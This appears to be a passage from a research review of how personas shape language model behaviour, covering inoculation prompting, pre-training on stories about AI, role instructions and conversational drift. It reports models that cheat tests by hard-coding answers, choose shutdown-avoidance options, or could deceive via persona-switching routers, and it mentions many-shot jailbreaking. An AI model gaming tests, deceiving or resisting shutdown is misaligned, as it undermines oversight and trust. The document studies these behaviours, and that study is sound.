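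Tan and colleagues explain inoculation without referring to character. A prompt that asks for Spanish makes a Spanish reply less surprising, and training makes only small adjustments for text the model already expects, so there is little pressure to change how the model behaves everywhere. This account often agrees with conditioning, because evidence that every hypothesis predicts doesn't favor any of them. To test the role of earlier associations, the researchers first trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". Afterwards, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals, for unclear reasons.

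Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In one case, a Qwen model with no earlier post-training was trained on programs that passed the single visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for this cheat, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less often than a model trained without the request. With two of the four prompts tested, it also wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, although every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples without learning to cheat.

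They also checked whether the prompts that best elicit a behavior before training are the best ones to inoculate against it, as both explanations imply. Across four settings, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The Qwen model was an exception, because the prompts worked as inoculation even though none of them made it cheat before training. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave", though that substitution doesn't obviously change what a reply reveals about anyone's character.

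The unwanted character remains in the model after inoculation. Tan and colleagues brought back misaligned answers with a short system prompt about the security of the model's code. This surprised them because the prompt contained no malicious instructions. They suggest that an inoculated model may learn to express a trait only when something in the context triggers it.

### Descriptions of AI in the pre-training data

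The conditioning formula also contains the prior, p(persona), which comes from pre-training. If web text mostly describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, a model playing an AI assistant might start from those descriptions. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary data, and another got data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

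The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one aligned with human interests and one misaligned. The misaligned option might let the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. One set of questions came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. A second set, from textbooks, had none, so it tests whether the effect extends to situations the added documents don't cover.

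| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. On the article questions, the log odds of a misaligned choice fell by about 2.1 with the good examples and rose by only 0.24 with the bad ones. Ordinary web text may already contain so many stories about dangerous AI that a few million more add little.

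All four models then went through the same post-training. When the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pre-trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI. Pre-training therefore affected the default character even after post-training on millions of dialogues. But the evidence comes from forced choices in written scenarios, and the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned misuse such as toxic content, not deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

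After the same post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary data. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that a prior favoring a misaligned Assistant would leave the model more misaligned than the others. Marks and colleagues summarize the study as showing, in part, that descriptions of malign AI make the post-trained assistant more malign, but this main comparison doesn't support that. Tice and colleagues did get a lasting increase in misalignment when they added the documents in other ways. To explain the reversal, they cite earlier work suggesting that a bad behavior can be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

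### Training on first-person reactions

The study by Wu and colleagues comes closest to the advance prediction that critics asked for. It starts from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, coping, attention, memory and explanations of events. If fine-tuning teaches a model what sort of character is speaking, then fine-tuning it on immediate thoughts that reflect one such belief should also change its responses in the other four areas.

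Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone holding one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each belief had about 343 reactions, almost none of which named it. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models on one belief at a time, then tested them on a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one per belief. Before training, the models chose the reply matching a given belief about 17% of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose its reply between 31% and 41% of the time on the kinds of question the training had not covered.

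The belief also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer, the incapable version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. The training had changed how often the models used their knowledge but not the knowledge itself, as one would expect from a character who doubts their abilities.

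The size of the shift also depended on how the same sentences were presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. This supports the idea that examples teach a model about a speaker, though even the worksheets had about half the effect of the model's own replies. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgments about Sam slightly more than their judgments about themselves. Their judgments about other people also changed, including those about a person who never appeared in the training data.

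Wu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with placing the belief in the prompt, which tests the conditioning view directly. The prompts reproduced the behavioral effects of fine-tuning in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In the other two, both competence tasks in Qwen3 8B, only fine-tuning had the effect.

Some details fit a human-like character less well. Models trained to seem unlovable shifted more towards replies about being worthless. Beck's theory describes a way of interpreting events, but much of the general shift was a higher chance of producing certain sentences whatever had happened. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favored the trained belief over similar ones. Still, the training changed the default well beyond its own setting, as the models kept 44% to 88% of the shift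 with a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt. They didn't become generally malicious, since at most 0.1% of their answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned.

### Changes that go beyond selection

If post-training only selected a character for the assistant's turn, it should not affect how the model writes the user's turn. Marks and colleagues tested this with a coin flip. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on the flip. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant one of its least preferred. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

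The result from a single pair of tasks might reflect a habit of writing "heads", so the researchers combined five preferred and five dispreferred tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, for 50 versions in total. The post-trained model put substantially more probability on the outcome it preferred. Its base model typically stayed near 50%, the correct prediction for a fair coin. Post-training therefore changed how the model predicts events in the world of the conversation, including ones outside the Assistant's control.

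Marks and colleagues cite work that found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one setting, were specific to the post-trained model. Many of these features relate to refusals or to the markers of the chat format. Even a few such features could have a large effect on behavior, because a single feature for refusing requests could affect many conversations.

Evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning can teach a model new skills. In one study, language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that later training mostly draws out what is already there. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues conclude that the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong.

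### What stands behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what produces the Assistant, if it is a character. One view, which they compare to an operating system, extends Janus's simulator picture to post-trained models, so the Assistant has goals but the network does not. The main argument for this view is that adapting what pre-training built is simpler than building a second agent. Pre-training already gives a network flexible machinery for modeling people with aims, and post-training targets behavior that a helpful person could plausibly show. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The cat-poem test is also consistent with this view, because outside the chat format the post-trained model looked like an ordinary predictor with no aims of its own. On this view, the coin-flip result comes from the Assistant's traits carrying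 over into other text.

At the other extreme is the view that the network itself is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Internet users depict it as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a friendly mask. The argument for this view starts with systems that learned chess and Go without human games to copy, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. Whatever drives their play can't be a persona from human text. Enough reinforcement learning might produce something similar in a language model, and the coin flip could then reflect the network's own preferences. But such an agent should sometimes pursue its aims outside chats, where Marks and colleagues typically see no coherent goals.

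What they call a router falls between these extremes. It is a simple mechanism that decides which persona to use. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and then switch personas. The system would pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it. A router could also deceive people while all its personas were honest. If a developer trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could answer questions about them as a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020 and answer all other questions as a better-informed one.

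This possibility matters for safety because a check for dishonest personas could miss it. One reader proposed training a detector on a persona's deception and testing whether it also responds to this kind of switching. The reader also asked why nothing should exist between a crude router and a full agent, and was told that these are only points on a spectrum.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning may distort the Assistant without replacing it. A model trained heavily on difficult tasks would keep the same character, but pressure to succeed would change what traits such as honesty mean, until the Assistant no longer resembled anyone in the pre-training text. Persona selection would then describe earlier models better than later ones. Marks and colleagues accept that larger-scale post-training could weaken their account. They add that the account did not seem to them to become a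 worse guide to behavior during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

### The Assistant as a self-model

Other critics question the comparison with role play. In the simulator picture, the Assistant and a character such as John F. Kennedy have the same standing, since both are personas that the right context or training can select. These critics argue that the Assistant differs because it is a workable self-model, a description of the system accurate enough to predict what happens to it.

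The Assistant's expectations fit a language model's situation better than a simulated Kennedy's would. The Assistant expects users, files and code, and usually encounters them, while a simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign a check and would soon have to solve programming problems in languages invented after his death. The Assistant's description of itself also has sources besides the developers' wishes. Pre-training text contains a great deal about how language models work, and reinforcement learning lets a model act and receive the results. A capable network might even draw conclusions about itself from features of its output, such as fluency in dozens of languages.

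On this view, developers are free to choose some of the Assistant's traits but not others. No existing fact determined that Anthropic's model should be named Claude, and much of its personality is equally open. But evidence can confirm or refute a claim about what the system can do. The critics predict that if developers trained a model on many coding tasks while telling it that it is Kennedy, it would be difficult to end up with a system that still describes itself as a president in the 1960s.

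Supporters of the role-play view reply that studies of network internals show no clear difference in kind between the Assistant and other characters. The critics consider this weak evidence. A man who comes to believe he is Jesus presumably still uses the same parts of his brain to think about himself and the world, so a brain scan might show little difference. The critics would instead compare how accurately each character predicts the system's own behavior, and they expect the Assistant to do better than the Kennedy character.

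## What a role instruction changes

The Assistant is a model's default persona, and a role instruction can move the model away from it without any training. "You are a cardiologist" makes a cardiologist a more likely author of the text that follows, which shifts the probabilities for the next token. The effect can build up over a long answer, because the first sentences in a cardiologist's manner are further evidence about the author.

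A role instruction can change an answer's style, the opinions in it, the knowledge the model uses and whether the answer is correct, and these don't always change together. Because a role instruction adds almost no information about the subject, it can improve accuracy only where the model would otherwise have left some of its knowledge unused. It can also make a model more likely to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

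*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a role changing which knowledge a model uses. A user asked for Python code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model added a method for dealing with the small number of sepsis cases in the data. It also warned that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. None of this information was in the four added words, so the model must already have known it.

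### The effect of a single attribute

Opinions and choices are easier to measure, because a question can have two fixed answers, A and B. Zhou and colleagues calculate the log odds of A over B, z, for two prompts that differ in one attribute of the person, then subtract one value from the other to get the attribute's effect. For example, if a base model has z = 0.3 when the person likes risk and z = −0.2 when the person avoids it, the effect is 0.5. If post-training changes these values to 1.4 and 0.4, the effect becomes 1.0. Post-training also makes A more likely under both prompts, but the subtraction removes this shared shift.

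Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and hobbies, using 287 short statements. They questioned their seven pairs of base and post-trained models, which have about 7 to 9 billion weights each. They asked the models to give opinions, such as whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, to choose between two activities, or to judge someone's behavior.

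Post-training changed the effects unevenly. Their average size after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times the size before, depending on the pair. In OLMo-3, training on written examples strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of the person's gender for all three question types. The experiments don't identify the cause.

To test whether this unevenness followed a consistent pattern, the researchers calculated a multiplier for each combination from 181 questions and used it to predict the effects on 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, separate multipliers predicted the effects better than a single multiplier for all attributes, but the typical error fell only from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. The typical effect was 1.72, so even the better predictions missed much of the effect on individual questions. Under the strictest test, separate multipliers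 significantly improved predictions only for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

The later training on pairs of better and worse replies came closer than the earlier training on written examples to strengthening all the effects by the same factor, which was about 1.8 in OLMo-3. The researchers could separate the stages in three models. In those models, multiplying all the effects by one number removed 69% to 78% of the error that came from assuming the later stage changed nothing. The same method removed only 3% to 37% for the earlier stage.

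Rewording the prompt made earlier measurements less useful. In all six pairs tested, multipliers calculated from the new wording predicted better than the old ones, even when the researchers rescaled the old ones to match the new overall strength. The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mainly because both sets had a large average. Without the average, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.63. Rewording also made earlier measurements less useful within a finished model, with no base model for comparison. A finding about which attributes matter most may therefore hold for only one phrasing. Changing only the sample questions at the start of the prompt often did less harm.

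Multipliers taken from one model also transferred poorly to another. In 40 of 42 transfers, they predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model.

### Strong effects and real people

Researchers often use personas to estimate how groups of people would answer a survey, but models that respond more strongly to personas don't necessarily give better estimates. Zhou and colleagues used US survey data to compare two versions of a model at a time. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more strongly to personas was worse at predicting people's answers. In the worst case, it gave people's actual answers about a quarter of the probability that the other version did, on average (a difference of 1.41 in natural-log units).

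The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so the comparison can't separate responsiveness from other effects of post-training. Much of the disadvantage of choosing the more responsive version came from overconfidence. The disadvantage almost disappeared when the researchers fitted one temperature to each model using human answers.

Adjusting the temperature can make answers less extreme, but it can't change which of two groups is more likely to say yes. On a separate set of survey questions, the models got the direction of the difference between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. A role instruction can therefore produce large, high-confidence differences between groups in the wrong direction.

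### Roles in everyday tasks

Most people who give a chatbot a role want help with a task. Ji and colleagues collected real conversations in which users had assigned a role, then made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. Both versions contained the same constraints, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked whether the answers met these constraints, and a language model graded the answers against a checklist that didn't mention the role.

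The table gives results for five of the eight models. Expert depth, scored from 1 to 5, measures whether an answer goes beyond a generic explanation, for instance by setting priorities and covering difficult cases.

| Model | Expert depth, without and with a role | Constraints followed, without and with a role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 85% → 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78% → 58% |
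| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 75% → 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89% → 59% |

With a role instruction, expert depth rose in six of the eight models and stayed about the same in Claude and Llama. Strict instruction-following dropped by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. All eight then followed the constraints in 52% to 60% of cases, however well they had done without a role.

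The drop in instruction-following is the firmer result because a program measured it and adjusting for answer length barely changed it. The losses were largest for constraints on the body of an answer and smaller for constraints on its outer form. The conditioning account is one possible explanation. Few cardiologists write guidelines without commas, so evidence that a cardiologist is writing would make the model less likely to obey a ban on commas.

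The gains in depth depend more on the grader, which was one of the Qwen models in the study. But the gains persisted when Gemini, GPT and Claude models regraded a sample, and the original grader agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Scores for factual correctness were less reliable, since roles seemed to help or harm correctness depending on which model did the grading.

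Roles also led most models to include slightly more claims with no visible support. The increase disappeared once the researchers accounted for answer length, because longer answers gave the models more opportunities to add such claims. In the largest Qwen model, a third of these claims were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. The researchers didn't check whether the claims were false.

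These models also seem to find it easier to sound like an expert than to reason from that expert's point of view. GPT-5.4 scored 91 out of 100 for suitable tone and vocabulary but 68 for reflecting the role's perspective. The comparison is rough because human raters often disagreed with the grader about tone.

### Expert roles and accuracy

In an early study of "in-context impersonation", Salewski and colleagues (2023) had models answer factual questions as experts in particular fields. They also varied traits such as age and education. But as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*, the study didn't test the models without a role. It could therefore compare experts with other characters, but couldn't show whether an expert role improved on the model's default performance.

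Later results differ. According to Ji and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that roles had only small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy. Basil and colleagues (2025) concluded that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that performance fell on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge but rose on tasks that depend more on behavior taught in post-training.

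Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models with and without roles on 27 sets of questions with known answers, covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the question sets, depending on the model and the type of expert. Roles tailored to each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", improved accuracy on average, while a standard role for the whole subject had no significant average effect. But even tailored roles sometimes reduced accuracy. With very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the question sets, twice as many as it improved on.

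Irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", also changed the models' accuracy. On average they lowered it, and in the worst cases it fell by almost 30 percentage points. The worst cases used the most harmful of twelve names or six colors for each question set, so a typical name does less damage. Explicitly telling models to ignore such details helped only the largest ones, those with at least 70 billion weights.

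Given these results, "expert" roles are a poor general method for improving accuracy in post-trained models. The Professor Smith prompt helped much more, but it was used with a model that otherwise tended to repeat common mistakes from the internet. A post-trained model already answers much as a knowledgeable person would, so an expert role has less to correct.

How much a role affects accuracy also depends on training. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer is right. Before this training, one model's accuracy on a set of math problems ranged from 28.6% to 46.0% depending on its role. Afterwards, it ranged from 34.0% to 49.6%. When the researchers also varied the role during training, the range narrowed to between 41.0% and 48.6%.

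They explain the narrowing with an idealized formula in which training with a role adds 1/β to the log odds of a correct answer, where β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose one role starts at 50% accuracy and another at 80%. Adding 3 to the log odds raises them to 95% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 4. The roles' underlying effect, measured as the difference in log odds, stays the same.

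### Characters who should know less

Playing a role faithfully sometimes requires giving worse answers. Someone who asks a model to play a kindergartener doesn't want fluent algebra, but training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward answering like a child. Oh and colleagues had two models solve math problems in this role, and a third model judged which sounded more like a kindergartener. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B, which hadn't had this kind of training, in 50% of comparisons and the much larger Qwen3 32B, which had, in 33%, with the rest tied. The two models differ in many other ways, so a controlled test is more informative. In that test, the same training lowered a model's score for staying in character only slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, while varying the role during training raised it to 3.41.

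The models in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study also adjusted little to a character's schooling. On average, each step up in education, from uneducated to graduate level, raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy usually followed the expected order of education levels in the largest Llama and Gemma models, but mostly didn't in the smaller models and all the Qwen models.

A character can also know too much because the context contains facts the character has no way of knowing. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 480 scenes. For example, two guards might use a language the character doesn't understand to discuss where a key is hidden. If the character then mentions the right place, it could be a lucky guess. Zhang therefore created a second version of each scene in which only the hidden fact differed, and used mentions of that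 version's fact to estimate how often a character would guess correctly.

Across 11 open models, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Yet most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, but changing both the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points.

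Asking a model to reason first rarely helped, but leaving the hidden facts out of the context did. Models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author, rather than playing the character, leaked those facts nearly as much, so the problem isn't specific to playing a role.

Developers can't use this remedy for knowledge in the weights. A model playing a medieval monk has already learned about smartphones, even if the context never mentions them. *CHARM* (2026), a test built around characters from many cultures, measures two abilities separately. It first asks whether the character has heard of something from a later period or another fictional world, then asks a factual question about that thing without mentioning that the character shouldn't know it. Both parts are needed because Zhang's results show that a model can recognize a character's limits and still ignore them.

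### Unusual combinations of views

Inferring an author from a few cues works best when the author is typical. If a description mentions climate activism, a model can predict the person's views on coal fairly well. The prediction fails for an activist who opposes closing coal plants because the electricity grid might become unstable. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) calls such a view incongruous, meaning that the person really holds it even though the rest of the description makes it unlikely.

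Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, measured how well models could take on personas whose views were typical or untypical of their demographic group. The models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards the untypical personas, and the effect was strongest for political personas. The researchers suspect that the models overgeneralize from the demographic label, because most people in a group hold its usual views. They also found that training on human preferences made models express a narrower range of views, which leads to shallower portraits of a group.

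Chu and colleagues gave three small open models a person's backstory and asked them to predict that person's answers to survey questions. On average, the models were right 27% to 29% of the time. On politics, all three scored 13.8%, perhaps because they gave the same answers for everyone. A method that trained the models on people's answers raised the averages to between 38% and 41%. These scores combine typical and unusual views, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the unusual ones.

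### Leakage into unrelated answers

An attribute can also affect answers that seem unrelated to it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* describes a test in which a model chose between a bright orange phone case and a dull gray one for a user. Changing only the user's attitude to risk could change the model's choice. This isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt didn't mention the user's taste in colors, so if the training text associates risk-taking with bright colors, a good predictor should use that association.

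The researchers therefore added a sentence saying that the user had no preference between bright and muted colors. The user's choices could still favor one kind of color, but they should no longer have depended on risk. Across 477 simulated situations, the user's main attribute still shifted the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference instead, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of cases.

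In 515 of 800 tests on a second set of questions, a model's choices shifted by more than the threshold even though it correctly reported the user's lack of preference at least 90% of the time. Failure to register the user's statement therefore does not explain these shifts. Interventions inside the networks suggest that the leak occurs mainly when the model compares the options.

The similarity between "risky" and "bright" explains only part of this. A user's attitude to time also affected the choice between horizontal and vertical layouts, neither of which is obviously more intense. When the reds and blues were equally vivid, two models almost never leaked, while two others leaked on more than four-fifths of the questions.

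Leakage can distort an experiment. In another test, cautious and risk-loving personas chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. They were told that the brochure colors were random and that the user had no color preference. Changing the persona's attitude to risk moved the choice by 95 percentage points when the volatile fund had a bright brochure, but by 69.5 points when the colors were swapped. The large differences came from three of the five models.

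Stating a definite preference about the unrelated choice reduces leakage by settling that choice, but it also changes the user being described. The stated preference can leak too. Telling some models that the user liked muted colors also made risky business decisions less likely.

### Short labels and detailed backstories

A label such as "conservative" leaves the model to infer nearly everything else about the person, usually from what is typical, while a detailed backstory leaves less to infer. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles produced characters whose personality questionnaire scores were more stable and easier to tell apart. The scores of whole simulated populations also came closer to those of real ones. This is evidence that backstories help make characters varied and consistent, but it doesn't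 show that the characters give the right answer to any particular question.

Adding detail to a role instruction can also weaken the effect of individual traits. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full profile, it kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own in the base models. The rest of the profile may already suggest much of what the trait would, or a single line may have less influence in a prompt of several thousand tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the calculations.

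Backstories didn't prevent leakage either. In the experiments with unrelated choices, the main attribute still affected choices in 41% to 71% of situations after the researchers added detailed life stories. A long description can make a character more distinct without specifying which details matter for a given question.

A short label inside a longer description can still have a large effect when it bears directly on the questions, as "right-authoritarian" did in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment. Their model was larger than Zhou and colleagues' models and had been post-trained, which can also change how much each attribute influences the answers relative to the others. When Zhou and colleagues combined a person's country with a preference relevant to the question, post-training reduced the country's relative influence in three models and increased it in one.

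## How a long conversation changes the character

A role instruction usually appears once, at the start of the context, but every reply is added to the context for the next one. If a reply sounds like a certain persona, it is evidence that this persona is speaking, which makes another such reply more likely. This feedback loop can turn a slight tendency into a stable character. It can also weaken an assigned persona if the replies sound more like the default Assistant.

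### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a model starts a chat as either the Assistant or a cynical persona, with odds of 4 to 1 against the cynic. Suppose also that each turn doubles the cynic's odds, regardless of the earlier turns.

| Turns so far | Odds of the cynic | Probability of the cynic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 against | 20% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 against | 33% |
| 2 | even | 50% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 in favor | 80% |
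| 6 | 16 to 1 in favor | 94% |

Turns in a real conversation depend on earlier ones. An Assistant that has made one cynical joke may make another to stay consistent, so the second joke is weaker evidence of a cynic than the first. Users also repeat themselves, so ten versions of the same complaint are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The table also assumes that every turn is evidence for the same character. Suppose instead that the cynic writes a cynical reply 80% of the time and the Assistant 40% of the time. A cynical reply still doubles the cynic's odds, but any other reply cuts them to a third. If the cynic's probability starts at 20%, the chance of a cynical reply is 48%. Such a reply raises the cynic's probability to 33%, and any other reply lowers it to about 8%, so the average stays at 20%, which is the martingale property again. If an ideal predictor sampled both sides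 of many long chats, the loop would push each chat toward one character, but the cynic's overall share would not grow, with about one in five chats settling on the cynic and the rest on the Assistant.

The character therefore drifts consistently in one direction only if something pushes it that way turn after turn. The push could come from user messages that always suit the persona, sampling settings that favor likelier replies, or a slight lean in the model's own replies. A lean of 0.1 in log odds per turn would move the odds of the persona from 4 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favor after 30 turns.

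Conversations between two copies of a model are a good place to look for such a lean, because no human interrupts it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's enthusiasm with slightly more of its own.

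Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, both with copies of themselves and with other models. When debating their own copies, different models started with similar replies but moved towards different styles. Repeated runs ended in similar places, even when the researchers replaced the debating roles with neutral ones. Their score for how far apart these endpoints lie is weaker evidence, because they treat any value above one as separation, but the formula gives a value above one even when two models' endpoints overlap completely. In mixed pairs, some models had more influence than others. Claude Haiku moved other models towards habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

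A model's own text can also make its answers worse. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became less accurate on one set of factual questions even when the added context was their own earlier answer. Adding false statements lowered accuracy far more, from 79.4% to 22.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How quickly examples add up

The fitted curve from Bigelow and colleagues shows how much the lack of independence matters. With N examples of a persona in the context, they write the log odds of the persona as

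log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly later examples lose value. The term a·m is the effect of steering, which means adding a direction to the network's internal activations while it runs. m is how much of the direction the researchers add, and a is how strongly the model responds.

Without steering, the cynic example has b = −log 4 and γ = log 2. If α is 0, every turn counts fully, and the odds are even after two turns and 16 to 1 after six. If α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the persona still eventually dominates, but much more slowly, with even odds after four turns and 16 to 1 after 36.

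Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes likelier than not:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering and examples both add to the log odds, so a little steering can replace several examples. With α at 0.5, steering that doubles the cynic's odds reduces the threshold N* from four turns to one. Near this threshold, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can abruptly change the model's answers. Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed thresholds. They suggest that such predictions could help address many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with examples of a model giving harmful answers until the model gives them too.

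The curve has been fitted only to small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and mostly to yes-or-no answers. It describes averages over many contexts better than single conversations. The steering term holds only for moderate steering, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The persona examples came from existing sets of questions, and every answer matched the persona. The results therefore cover how context strengthens a persona, but not the other half of the loop, in which the model produces that context.

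### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more natural conversations, without assigning personas. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposed statements. They measured behavior by having it choose an action that implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. Another model judged which side the action favored.

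Two of the tasks were deliberate attempts to change a model's position. In debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince the other using a set technique, such as giving relevant facts or encouraging empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and the models often disagreed on them at the start.

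In one of the other two tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. In the other, it researched the same subjects on the web. Neither task had a persuader. Before and after each task, the model answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, first for stated beliefs and then for behavior. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of giving relevant facts.

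| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
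| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Debate and persuasion had larger effects than reading, but the questions also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap. Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did in every model. Geng and colleagues think this is because research tools keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. In most models, behavior changed about as much after research as after reading.

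The researchers also varied the length of persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. Most of the change in stated beliefs came early, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. Testing only a model's stated beliefs could therefore miss later changes in its behavior.

A model can change its answer without moving towards the text it read. Claude changed 18.4% of its stated beliefs after reading, but it moved a net of only 4.5 percentage points towards the source's politics, for conservative and progressive texts alike, so many of its changes must have canceled out. Across the models, conservative texts generally had larger effects, probably because most initial answers were progressive and had more room to move in a conservative direction.

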